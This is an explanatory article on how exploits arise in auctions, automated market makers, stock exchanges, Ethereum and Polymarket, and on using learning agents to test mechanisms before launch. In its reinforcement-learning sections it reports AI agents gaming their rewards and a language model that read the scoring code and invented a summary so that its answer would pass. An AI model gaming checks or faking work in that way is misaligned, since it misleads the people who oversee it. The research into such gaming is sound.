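# Finding exploits in markets, auctions and incentive schemes with learning agents

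## Mechanisms, exploits and agents that learn

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that maps participants' actions or reports to allocations and payments. Auctions, stock exchanges and tax schedules are mechanisms, as are the schemes that reward computer operators for maintaining a blockchain, a transaction ledger that many computers keep jointly. Designers build each mechanism for a purpose. For example, an auctioneer may want the item to go to the bidder who values it most, and an exchange operator wants prices that reflect what buyers and sellers know. Participants mainly want profit, and sometimes they find an exploit, which is a repeatable strategy that is profitable within the rules as implemented but defeats one of the mechanism's purposes.

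People have long searched for such strategies by hand. Programs now do much of the searching, and some learn from experience instead of following a programmer's plan. Designers can use the same programs for adversarial testing, rewarding them for finding exploits in a simulated copy of the rules before real money depends on those rules.

### What the designer assumes

Mechanism design, which grew out of work by the economists Leonid Hurwicz and William Vickrey, starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that produce it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls it "game theory run in reverse". The designer assumes that participants pursue their own interest, know things the designer does not, and settle into an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Some aims conflict even under these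 assumptions. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rules for a trade between two parties with private valuations can guarantee efficiency, a balanced budget and willing participation all at once. A flaw that a tester finds may therefore be one that no designer could have avoided.

Two auctions show what good rules can achieve. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to a bidder and the best rival bid is 7. A bid of 10 would win but gain nothing, while a bid of 7.01 would gain 2.99. The bidder therefore wants to bid below its true value, by an amount that depends on its guess about the rivals' bids. In the textbook case, n risk-neutral bidders have values drawn independently and uniformly between zero and a common maximum. The equilibrium bid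 is then (n − 1)/n times the bidder's value, which is half the value with two bidders and nine tenths with ten.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which the highest rival bid is 7. If the item is worth 10 to the bidder, a truthful bid of 10 wins and leaves a surplus of 3. A bid of 12 also wins at a price of 7, so overbidding gains nothing extra, and a bid of 5 loses the item. If the item is worth only 5 to the bidder, a truthful bid loses and costs nothing, whereas a bid of 8 wins at a price of 7, for a loss of 2. The best bid is the true value because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

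Incentive compatibility is the property that no participant gains by reporting falsely. Economists call it strategyproofness when it holds whatever the others do. The second-price auction has this property and the first-price auction lacks it. Write x(b, b′) for the probability of winning with bid b against a rival bid b′, and p(b, b′) for the payment. Strategyproofness, in the form that Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, use, requires that for every value v, every alternative bid b and every rival bid b′:

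v · x(v, b′) − p(v, b′) ≥ v · x(b, b′) − p(b, b′)

The guarantee applies to a bidder who acts alone in a single auction and understands the rules. Bidders do not always understand them. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares published laboratory results on second-price auctions with bids from language models. In one of the human experiments, only about half of the bids were truthful and about 40 percent were too high. Most of the older models bid too low.

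Newer models make this mistake far less, though a change in wording can still cause large errors in some of them. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) gave models values between 0 and 49 dollars. GPT-4o underbid by 3.3 dollars on average, while a group that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed the true value by an average of 0.03 dollars. The researchers then reworded the same rule, describing the payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 still bid its value, but Sonnet 5's average error rose to 8.7 dollars because it often derived the optimal bid for a first-price auction instead.

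Repetition causes a different failure. Advertisers commonly enter a value into software that then bids for them in a long run of auctions. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies the case where this software is a no-regret learner, an algorithm whose average payoff approaches that of the best fixed action in hindsight. In one simulation, two such learners with values of 1 and 0.5 bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions. Truthful bids would have set the price at 0.5, but the average price was about 0.27. The learner with the higher value soon learned to bid above 0.5 and won almost every time. The other learner lost whatever it bid, so it had no reason to raise its bid to 0.5.

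A user of bidding software can profit by overstating their value to it. Someone who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival at 0.5 always loses if they tell the software the truth, but if they claim a value of 1, they win nearly every auction at an average price below 0.4. The auction is strategyproof on its own, but not when combined with the bidding software. Aggarwal and colleagues extended the finding to deterministic truthful auctions in general, for cases where the winner learns at least as fast as the runner-up. They also showed that adding some randomness restores truthful bidding, because the weaker bidder's agent then wins occasionally and learns from it.

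### Prices from a formula

An automated market maker is a program that holds reserves of two or more assets and quotes prices by a formula. Uniswap, an exchange on the Ethereum blockchain, popularised a simple formula. *An analysis of Uniswap markets* (Angeris, Kao and colleagues, 2019) analyses it under the name "constant product market". If a pool holds x units of one asset and y of another, every trade must leave the product x × y unchanged, fees aside. The price of a very small trade is the ratio y/x. Each purchase makes the next one more expensive, because the buyer takes one asset out of the pool and puts the other in.

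Arbitrage is a set of trades that profits from inconsistent prices with little or no risk. Take two pools that trade ether, Ethereum's currency, against dollars, and ignore fees. Pool A holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollars, so ether costs about 2,000 dollars there. Pool B holds 100 ether and 220,000 dollars, for a price of about 2,200. A trader buys d ether from A and sells it to B:

- cost in A: 200,000 × d/(100 − d)
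- return in B: 220,000 × d/(100 + d)

The profit is largest when the last bit of ether costs as much in A as it sells for in B. This happens when (100 + d)/(100 − d) equals the square root of 1.1, which gives d ≈ 2.38. The trader pays about 4,881 dollars, receives about 5,119 and keeps about 238. The price in both pools is then about 2,099 dollars, so no profit remains. A larger trade earns less, and moving 5 ether loses about 50 dollars because it pushes A's price well above B's.

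Fees shrink the opportunity, and in this example a fee of about 4.7 percent in each pool would remove it. Angeris and colleagues show more generally that once traders have used up every arbitrage, a pool's price differs from the price on a large outside market by at most roughly the fee.

A money pump is a cycle of trades that returns a trader to their starting holdings plus a gain, and that the trader can repeat at someone else's expense. The two-pool trade is a poor money pump because it closes the price gap that made it profitable. The October 2020 attack on Harvest, a blockchain investment program, was more effective because the attacker could repeat it. According to *SoK* (2021), a survey of decentralised finance, the attacker used borrowed funds to distort the price of a dollar-pegged token on an automated market maker that Harvest consulted when it valued deposits. The attacker deposited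 60.6 million of the tokens, reversed the distortion and withdrew 61.1 million. Over thirty-two repetitions, the attacker drained 33.8 million dollars.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, it observes the state of its environment and picks an action using its policy, a rule from observations to actions. The environment returns the next state and a number called the reward, and the agent shifts its policy towards actions that have led to more reward over time. In Q-learning, a widely used version, the agent does this by estimating the long-run reward for each pair of state and action, and correcting one estimate per step.

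In the two-pool market, the state would be the four reserves, the action the amount of ether to move, and the reward the gain in dollars. An agent would lose about 50 dollars by moving 5 ether and gain about 158 by moving 1. After enough attempts, it should settle near 2.38 ether without being given the formula. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning needs only samples of states, actions and rewards, so it suits problems where a simulator is easier to build than a full mathematical model.

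The agent receives only the numbers that the rules as written produce, and moves towards whatever raises them, whether or not that serves the designer's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them, and several describe agents that earned reward in ways the designers did not intend. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers rewarded an agent with the game's score, expecting that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, catching fire and hitting other boats, and its average score was 20 percent above that of human players. In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let the shields recover and then hit them again,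 a cycle that yields more reward each time, like a money pump.

Both rewards look reasonable when considered apart from the environment. Points for hitting targets would have been harmless on a track where targets did not come back. The fault arose from how the reward and the environment combined, so a tester has to run the two together.

Garrido-Merchán describes mechanism design as "reward design seen from the other side". An economist starts with the desired behaviour and solves for rules that produce it, while a reward engineer writes the reward first and then observes the behaviour. Incentive compatibility then corresponds to a reward that an agent cannot profitably game. With one agent the result is an optimum, and with several it is an equilibrium, which is harder to predict. The parallel is limited because an auctioneer can choose the payments but not what the bidders want, whereas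 a reward engineer chooses the agent's objective. This is convenient for testing, since an agent rewarded for profit can stand in for a self-interested participant.

### Who finds exploits

The oldest kind of discoverer is a person who codes a strategy into a bot, which carries it out faster than the person could. On Ethereum, some bots read every pending transaction, copy any that would make money and pay a higher fee so that the copy executes first. Such a bot can act on opportunities its author never saw, but only if they fit the pattern the author coded.

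A solver is a program that finds the best answer to an explicit mathematical problem, so it needs the rules as equations. Angeris and colleagues showed that arbitrage against constant-product pools can be written as a convex problem, where a trade that no small change can improve is the best trade overall, and that a solver can handle several pools at once. If a solver proves that the best profit is zero, the model contains no profitable trade of that type, though the real market may still contain one if the equations don't describe it accurately.

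An agent can learn a policy without equations if it has a simulator and can make many attempts. It can find long sequences of actions, such as the shield cycle, that nobody had thought to pose as an optimisation problem. But its failures are harder to detect. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any sign of it.

A language-model agent can read the rules and reason about them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a folder of tasks in which one task file was empty. Without any practice on the task, the model opened the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of each answer, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. Every frontier model in the study gamed its instructions in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of open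 models, training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. The researchers deliberately made the exploits easy to carry out, so these figures measure readiness to cheat more than skill at finding a well-hidden flaw.

### Bugs and collusion

An ordinary software bug is a difference between what a program does and what its author meant to code. Many bugs, such as an arithmetic overflow that only makes a transaction fail, profit nobody. An exploit doesn't require a coding error. Harvest's program could value deposits exactly as its authors intended and still lose money, because it relied on a price that anyone with enough capital could move.

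Whether the two-pool case is an exploit also depends on the mechanism's intended purpose. *SoK* does not count a gap between a pool's price and the outside market as an exploit, since automated market makers depend on arbitrage to bring their prices into line with the market. The same gap becomes part of an exploit when another program relies on the pool's price. The intended purpose is often open to dispute.

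Some cases are both bug and exploit. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and its attacker made repeated calls to withdraw money that the rules entitled a user to withdraw only once. This type of attack works on programs that send a payment before they reduce the recipient's balance, because a recipient that is itself a program can request the money again before its balance drops. *From Technology to Society* (2020) treats the case as a software vulnerability combined with an economic attack. Dharna and colleagues find a similarly blurred boundary in reinforcement learning between a flawed reward and a faulty environment. They keep the distinction because the usual remedy is to revise the reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second.

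In tacit collusion, sellers hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement, and learning programs can come to do this unaided. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews the evidence, beginning with a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and co-authors. In that experiment, independent Q-learners that saw only their own payoff history raised their prices together, punished a rival that cut its price, and then returned to the high price. In field data from German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

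Learning agents can set high prices because of a statistical mistake rather than punishment. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) discusses a comparison in which Q-learners priced competitively when they could see what every price would have earned, but made this mistake and priced too high when they saw only the result of the price they had chosen.

The participants in these cases break no pricing rule and often no law, because many jurisdictions forbid only explicit agreements on price, as *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) points out. One participant can run the Harvest cycle alone, so a tester could find it by searching for a single agent's profit. Collusion needs the other participants to respond in kind, so a search against fixed opponents would miss it. Collusion also depends on which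 agents are paired. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of identical language-model agents colluded readily, but pairing one with a Q-learner kept prices from settling at a high level.

Bidders in an auction can gain as a group if they all bid low. Strategyproofness doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that no bidder can gain by acting alone and misreporting what the item is worth to them. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) found that when learning agents in a second-price auction can pay one another outside the auction, the seller's revenue can fall to zero.

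## What trading bots have found in working markets

The best-documented exploits come from working markets, because search engines, exchanges and blockchains record what participants do. In most of these cases, bots carried out a strategy that people had worked out.

### Bid cycles in search advertising

In 1997, the company later known as Overture began auctioning the advertising places beside search results. Advertisers bid an amount per click for a keyword, the highest bidder got the top place, and each advertiser paid its own bid whenever a user clicked its ad. These first-price auctions never closed, so an advertiser could change its bid at any time, and the ranking changed with it.

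Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, give an example in which a click is worth 60 cents to advertiser A and 80 cents to advertiser B. The two outbid each other a cent at a time until B bids 61 cents. A would now have to bid more than a click is worth to it to win the top place, so it drops to the minimum bid of 5 cents and keeps the lower place for much less. B then needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it lowers its bid too, and the two start outbidding each other again.

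Software made this bidding cycle routine. Advertisers gave Overture's "autobid" system a maximum price, and it raised their bids in one-cent steps to gain places and lowered them whenever they could keep their places for less. When two advertisers used such programs on the same keyword, their bids rose slowly and fell suddenly in a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky examined a year of bids on 1,000 top keywords, from June 2002 to June 2003, and found this pattern for most keywords most of the time.

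The cycle made the auction worse at allocating the top place and at raising revenue. B held the top place only about half the time, even though it valued the place more, and Overture collected low prices for much of each cycle. If Overture had only one place to sell and the price spent equal time at every step between 5 and 60 cents, it would earn an average of 32.5 cents per click, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction with truthful bids.

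To estimate the real loss, Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its true value and calculated what Overture would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction. A VCG auction charges each winner the value that other bidders lose because of its presence, which makes truthful bidding optimal. Revenue would have been about 7 percent higher on keywords with ten or more bidders, but the median change across all keywords was a 32 percent fall. Advertisers may never have bid their full value, in which case the method understates what the VCG auction would have raised. Even so, the case for changing the auction was much stronger on keywords with many bidders.

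Google chose a different rule, the generalised second-price auction, for the auctions it launched in February 2002, and Overture later adopted it. Each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below, usually plus a cent, so it no longer saves money by trimming its own bid to just above the next one.

With one place for sale, the generalized second-price auction is the ordinary second-price auction. With several, it is not incentive compatible, meaning that an advertiser can sometimes gain by bidding less than its true value, as Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) showed in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction*. In their example, the top place draws 200 clicks an hour and the next place 100, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 4 and 2 dollars. If all bid truthfully, the top advertiser pays 4 dollars per click and gains 200 × 6 = 1,200 dollars an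 hour. If it bid between 2 and 4 dollars instead, it would take the lower place at 2 dollars per click and gain only 100 × 8 = 800. But if the lower place drew 180 clicks, the same bid would gain 1,440 dollars, so the advertiser would do better to understate its value.

A VCG auction would remove this incentive. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines kept the simpler rule because VCG payments are hard to explain to advertisers. VCG also raises less money from the same bids, and advertisers might be slow to stop underbidding.

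Some strategic bidding continued after the repair. In spring 2005, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords about every seven minutes. On both Google and Yahoo, the same advertiser typically stayed on top for only 14 minutes. The value of a click is unlikely to change that often, which suggests strategic bidding, but they could not see the bids, so a technical cause remains possible. *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* describes a model in which bidding cycles can arise under both first-price and second-price rules, and reports evidence of them in bidding records from two search engines.

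### Stale quotes on stock exchanges

Most stock exchanges keep a continuous order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The exchange's computer handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Firms that post offers for others to accept have to change them whenever news moves the price.

Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at £100.00, and a jump in share-index futures in Chicago raises the share's value to £100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price. If a buy order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains 5 pence per share at the firm's expense. Traders call this sniping a stale quote, and economists call it latency arbitrage.

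Snipers need no secret information, since everyone sees the futures price move. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim showed in 2015 that the profit comes from the exchange's rule of processing messages one at a time, which means somebody wins even when all the firms are equally fast. If one firm tries to cancel its offer while nine equally fast rivals try to buy, a rival gets there first nine times in ten. Firms that post offers therefore set a wider gap between their buying and selling prices, which other investors pay. Traders also spend heavily on microwave links and specialised hardware to gain a few millionths of a second.

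Ordinary market data leave out the orders and cancellations that arrive too late, so for years nobody could measure the whole problem. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used a British regulator's legal powers to obtain every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015. The failed messages let them identify the losers of each race as well as the winner.

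The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth about 2 pounds, and roughly a fifth showed a loss when valued one second later. Yet races made up 22 percent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about 5 billion dollars a year across the world's stock markets, but this figure is an extrapolation and much less certain than the London counts.

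Profits from the races equalled 0.0053 percent of all trading outside races, while the typical cost of trading, measured by the gap between prices, was just over 0.03 percent. By this estimate, removing the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 percent.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval and then execute all matching orders at a single price. In the example, the firm would usually have time to cancel before the interval ended. If it didn't, the buyers would have to outbid each other for the share, which would push its price towards 100.05. A lead of a few microseconds would matter only if the news broke in the last instant of an interval.

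Some object that the harm is too small to justify a redesign. The head of a lobby group for high-speed traders called widespread latency arbitrage "a myth", but the London data show that races are common. The harm is half a hundredth of a percent, or 50 pence on a trade of 10,000 pounds, and whether that matters is a question of judgment. Electronic trading has lowered the overall cost of trading since the 1990s, but batch auctions would keep trading electronic and change only its timing.

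A more practical obstacle is that exchanges profit from the race. According to the Cato Institute, the usual view is that exchanges won't adopt batching because they earn most of their revenue by renting space for traders' servers next to their own. An exchange that switched alone would also have to compete with others still trading the same shares continuously. Regulators have not agreed on a remedy. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps (short delays on some orders), and the American exchange IEX uses one.

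### Fee wars and sandwich trades on Ethereum

Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, but traders still raced because the order within a block matters. When Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Flash Boys 2.0*, operators called miners assembled the blocks and normally put the transactions with the highest fees first. Transactions waited in public view until a miner included them. Traders therefore competed mainly by offering higher fees, though a fast connection helped them see and answer a rival's bid.

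One contest began on 15 November 2018, when somebody on the exchange TokenStore offered to buy an obscure token at about ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether and sell them for 0.93, a revenue of about 267 dollars. It could put both trades in a single transaction that would be cancelled as a whole if either failed, so it ran almost no risk.

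Two bots competed for the offer. Each repeatedly replaced its waiting transaction with one that offered a higher fee, and together they sent 85 bids in under 14 seconds. The winner paid about 5 dollars in fees and kept about 262. The loser's transaction also went into the block, but it failed and cost the bot about 1.50 dollars. Both bots kept bidding for several seconds after the winning bid, and at the highest price they reached, the winner would have lost money.

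Daian and colleagues counted at least 6 million dollars of revenue from such trades. In the median case, the winner kept 65 percent of the revenue after fees, partly because most opportunities attracted only one bot. The total excludes riskier strategies and exchanges they did not monitor.

The researchers also affected the market they were studying. They described the strategy publicly in August 2017 and ran their own bot, which succeeded in 58 percent of its attempts. Other bots soon outcompeted it, and most of the profitable bots in their data appeared shortly after the strategy was published. The timing suggests that disclosing an exploit before the rules change can help attackers, though it does not prove that the disclosure attracted these bots.

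They also warned that miners could profit by inserting their own trades or reordering other people's. They named this profit miner extractable value. If it grew large enough, miners might rewrite recent blocks to capture it, which would make the ledger unreliable.

In a sandwich trade, a bot places one transaction just before a user's trade and another just after it. Take the pool from the earlier arbitrage example, with 100 ether and 200,000 dollars, and again ignore fees. A user wants to buy ether with 20,000 dollars and would normally receive 9.09 ether. A bot sees the waiting transaction and arranges the following order:

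- the bot pays 10,000 dollars and receives 4.76 ether
- the user pays 20,000 dollars and receives 8.28 ether
- the bot sells its 4.76 ether for 11,941 dollars

The bot gains 1,941 dollars, and the user receives 0.81 ether less than they would have without the bot. Every trade follows the pool's formula. The profit depends entirely on the order of the trades, since the bot buys before the user pushes the price up and sells afterwards.

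Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount to receive, below which the order fails. If this user sets a minimum of 9 ether, the bot can spend only about 1,056 dollars in its first trade, and its gain falls to about 220 dollars. A higher minimum reduces the bot's gain further but makes the order more likely to fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

Users can also send transactions through private channels to hide them from bots watching the public queue, but whoever runs the channel still sees them. *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* (2022) studies the value that insiders and bots extract through these private pools. Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, most of whom use proposer-builder separation, in which specialist builders assemble the blocks and validators choose among them. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025)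 describes the goal of this separation as reducing validators' influence over the content and order of blocks. Sandwich trades remain possible because someone still chooses the order.

The bots can also be exploited. In June 2026, an attacker drained jaredfromsubway.eth, a bot known for sandwich trades. Such a bot commits its operator's money in response to transactions that strangers write, with only seconds to check them. Its trading program is in effect a mechanism itself, so an attacker who can predict its response may be able to profit from it.

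### Mispriced contracts on prediction markets

On Polymarket, a prediction market that runs on a blockchain, people trade contracts on future events. A YES contract pays one dollar if the event happens, and a NO contract pays one dollar if it doesn't. For an election with three candidates, Polymarket lists a YES and a NO contract for each candidate, and exactly one YES contract will pay.

These payments limit which prices are consistent with each other. If the three YES contracts cost 45, 30 and 20 cents, a trader can buy all three for 95 cents and receive a dollar after the election. If the YES prices are too high, at 47, 33 and 23 cents, the matching NO contracts cost about 53, 67 and 77 cents. Together they cost 1.97 dollars and pay 2 dollars, because two of the candidates must lose.

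Saguillo and colleagues searched Polymarket trades from April 2024 to April 2025 for accounts that had bought or sold such combinations. They estimated total profits of $39.6 million. The most successful account made about $2 million from roughly 4,000 transactions, a volume that suggests a bot.

Using a stricter method, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found only 291,424 dollars for the same period, less than 1 percent of the estimate by Saguillo and colleagues. Saguillo and colleagues had treated an account's trades as one arbitrage if they fell within about an hour, and did not require the trades to cover unlikely outcomes. A trader who bought YES, waited for the price to move and then bought NO could therefore count as an arbitrageur, despite having risked a loss between the two purchases.

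Gebele and colleagues counted a trade only if the trader assembled the complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or converted it through Polymarket's own software within about ten seconds of buying it. They excluded trades that paired YES and NO on a single outcome, which made up about 10.6 million dollars of the earlier total. Polymarket shows YES and NO as two views of one order book, and the views disagreed only 20 times in a week of data with 308 million messages. The stricter count probably misses some slow but genuine arbitrage, but it is the better estimate of nearly riskless profit because the larger, earlier total includes gains from trades that could have lost money.

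The conversion software affects which mispricings last. Since November 2023, a trader holding NO contracts on several outcomes has been able to exchange them immediately for cash and YES contracts on the remaining outcomes. The exchange doesn't work in reverse, so a trader who buys a cheap set of YES contracts generally has to wait for the result. In sampled hours from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which YES contracts were too cheap and only 36 in which NO contracts were. Over a longer period, they attributed $1.086 million of profit to conversions and about $32,000 to sets that traders held until the result. The median profit per conversion fell from about a dollar in mid-2024 to 8 cents in early 2026, which suggests that more bots were competing for the same errors.

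They also built a prototype of the missing exchange and found that it needs a final list of real outcomes to operate safely. Polymarket's software keeps placeholders for outcomes that nobody has added yet. A placeholder that never becomes a real outcome cannot win, so a NO contract on it is certain to pay a dollar. If the exchange handed out such contracts, it would create unbacked money.

Prices in separate markets can also be inconsistent with each other. A team cannot be more likely to win by at least two goals than to win at all. Suppose YES on "the team wins" costs 35 cents and NO on "the team wins by at least two goals" costs 60 cents. The pair costs 95 cents and pays at least $1 whatever happens, and $2 if the team wins by exactly one goal. According to *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026), traders do the same in basketball markets, buying the opposite of an overpriced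 contract because Polymarket does not support direct short selling.

Software can find links of this kind only if it can interpret the contracts. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to read the market descriptions and, with experts' help, identified 13 linked pairs around the 2024 US election. Traders had made only about $95,000 from these pairs. Few people were trading when the prices were inconsistent, so the possible profits were small.

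### Delayed prices and Polymarket's fees

In September 2025, Polymarket introduced contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency would rise over the next 15 minutes, and five-minute contracts followed in February 2026. The odds on Polymarket sometimes lagged behind prices on the large cryptocurrency exchanges. According to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets*, bots watched for these delays and traded when the odds were near 50 percent. If Bitcoin had just risen and the true chance of a rise over the full period was 55 percent, a 50-cent contract was worth 5 cents more than it cost. As in the stale-quote race, the bots traded on outdated prices. Here a single trade could lose money, but a bot could repeat the favorable bet thousands of times.

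In January 2026, Polymarket began charging fees on these markets, but only to takers, the traders who accept an offer that someone else has posted. According to Polymarket's documentation, the fee is the size of the trade multiplied by a fee rate and by p × (1 − p), where p is the contract's price. Since p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at 50 cents and 0.09 at 90 cents, the fee is highest near 50 cents, where the bots were trading.

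Finance Magnates presents the fee as a measure against latency arbitrage. The Defiant's *Polymarket Bets on Degens* attributes that explanation to users on social media, while Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* says the fee is meant to reward people who post offers. The fee could serve both purposes. It removes the bots' profit only when it exceeds what they gain from the delay, and ordinary users pay it too.

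The fee did not drive automated traders away. In *Faster, Shorter, More Automated*, an analysis for the data company Dune, Armani (2026) classified accounts by how often and at what hours they traded. Between mid-February and mid-March 2026, automated accounts still generated 55 percent of the volume in five-minute markets and 62 percent in 15-minute ones. Some of these bots may have used strategies that do not depend on delayed prices, so their share of volume is weak evidence about the exploit. Polymarket collected $23.7 million in fees in 83 days, including fees from sports and other markets.

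Polymarket has also experimented with delaying takers' orders. A post on the exchange site MEXC relayed traders' reports that Polymarket had quietly removed a half-second delay. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* describes a quarter-second delay during which takers cannot cancel. The delay gives other traders time to withdraw stale offers. Without the ban on cancelling, a bot could send an order, watch the price during the delay, and cancel if the price moved against it.

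### What the record leaves out

None of these cases shows a learning agent discovering a new type of exploit in a live market. Programmers wrote the simple rule that Overture's autobidder followed, engineers built the systems that race for stale quotes, and Daian and colleagues wrote their own arbitrage bot. Some of the anonymous bots on Ethereum and Polymarket may use machine learning, but trading records don't show how their strategies were developed.

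The record also contains only exploits that somebody noticed and could measure. Researchers could not see the London races until they obtained the failed messages. Ethereum's ledger keeps only the final transactions, so Daian and colleagues had to run their own computers around the world to record the losing bids. A profitable strategy that looks like ordinary trading, or that its owner uses sparingly, might never appear in such studies. We therefore cannot estimate from the known cases how common exploits are. These cases probably overrepresent strategies that bots repeat often and that leave traces in public data.

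| Case | Rule that made it possible | Who devised it and what ran it | Money involved | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid cycles at Overture | Advertisers pay their own bid and can change it at any time | Advertisers and programmers; autobidders | Revenue about 7% below a truthful auction on popular keywords (Edelman and Ostrovsky) | Generalised second-price auction |
| Stale quotes on stock exchanges | The exchange handles messages one at a time | Trading firms; high-speed programs | About 5 billion dollars a year worldwide (Aquilina and colleagues) | Speed bumps at some exchanges; batch auctions proposed |
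| Fee wars on Ethereum | Higher fees buy an earlier place in the block | Programmers; arbitrage bots | At least 6 million dollars in revenue by 2019 (Daian and colleagues) | Proposer-builder separation |
| Sandwich trades on Ethereum | Waiting trades are public and their order affects the price | Programmers; sandwich bots | 1,941 dollars in the worked example, or 220 with a minimum set | Minimum amounts and private channels |
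| Inconsistent contracts on Polymarket | Related contracts trade at separate prices | Traders; partly bots | 291,424 dollars (Gebele and colleagues) or 39.6 million (Saguillo and colleagues) in the same year | One-way conversion; two-way prototype |
| Delayed prices on Polymarket | Posted offers lag behind outside prices | Traders; bots | Bots' profits unknown; 23.7 million dollars in fees across all charged markets (Armani) | Taker fees and order delays |

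## Defining the exploit, the attacker and the simulation

A tester looking for exploits before launch must first define what counts as one. The search program needs a number to maximise, and whoever reads its output must be able to tell an exploit from good trading. The tester also has to decide what the attacker can do and build a simulation of the market to run the attacks in. Any of these choices can change the test's result, even if the mechanism's rules stay the same.

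### A measurable criterion

The tester can run the simulated market twice with the same random events, once with the suspicious strategy and once with a baseline of normal behaviour. Three differences between the runs matter:

- excess profit: what the attacker earns beyond a normal participant in the same position
- loss to others: how much less the other participants earn
- damage to purpose: how far a score of the mechanism's health falls

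The choice of baseline affects the definitions of the exploit, the attacker and the simulation. In an auction, the natural baseline is a truthful bid, and on an electricity grid, it is the power a customer would have drawn anyway. If the tester compares the attacker with someone who does nothing, every competent trader shows an excess profit.

Profit alone is a poor criterion for identifying exploits. The two-pool arbitrage corrects the pools' prices, and a repair that blocked it would leave those prices wrong. But the trader's 238 dollars come out of the pools, so the trade looks like an exploit whether it is judged by profit or by loss to others.

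In research on electricity markets, a strategy counts as an economic attack if it raises the participant's expected profit, worsens the health of the grid, and can be reproduced regularly. The first condition excludes vandalism, the second excludes useful arbitrage, and the third excludes luck.

The second condition requires a health score, which depends on the mechanism. For an auction, it could be the share of items that go to the bidder who values them most, and for an exchange the cost that an ordinary investor pays to trade. Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2022), in *Equitable Marketplace Mechanism Design*, scored a simulated stock exchange by how evenly its investors shared the profits. With n investors, profits yᵢ and average profit μ, the version of the index they used is, before weighting:

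GE = (1/2n) × Σ [(yᵢ/μ)² − 1]

Two investors who earn 6 and 4 dollars give a score of 0.02, and two who earn 9 and 1 give 0.32. The index splits into inequality within each class of investor and inequality between classes, so a tester can see, for example, whether ordinary investors are losing to professional ones. Dwarakanath and colleagues then had a learning agent set the exchange's fees. As they varied the weight on each class, the fees shifted to favour the class with the most weight, so choosing a score involves choosing whom the mechanism should protect.

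This index is unreliable as an exploit test in markets where one trader's gain is mostly another's loss. It divides by the average profit, which is close to zero in such markets, so small changes produce enormous scores. Reporting the average profit of each class separately is cruder but avoids this problem.

### Two prosecutions

American courts have also had to distinguish fraud from clever use of a program's rules. In two Manhattan cases, much depended on what the designers had written down.

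Mango Markets was a blockchain program that let users borrow against their holdings, which it valued automatically. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to inflate the price of the program's own token, MNGO. He then used contracts on MNGO as collateral to borrow about $110 million in other users' cryptocurrency, which prosecutors say he never meant to repay. Eisenberg called this a legal trading strategy, but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

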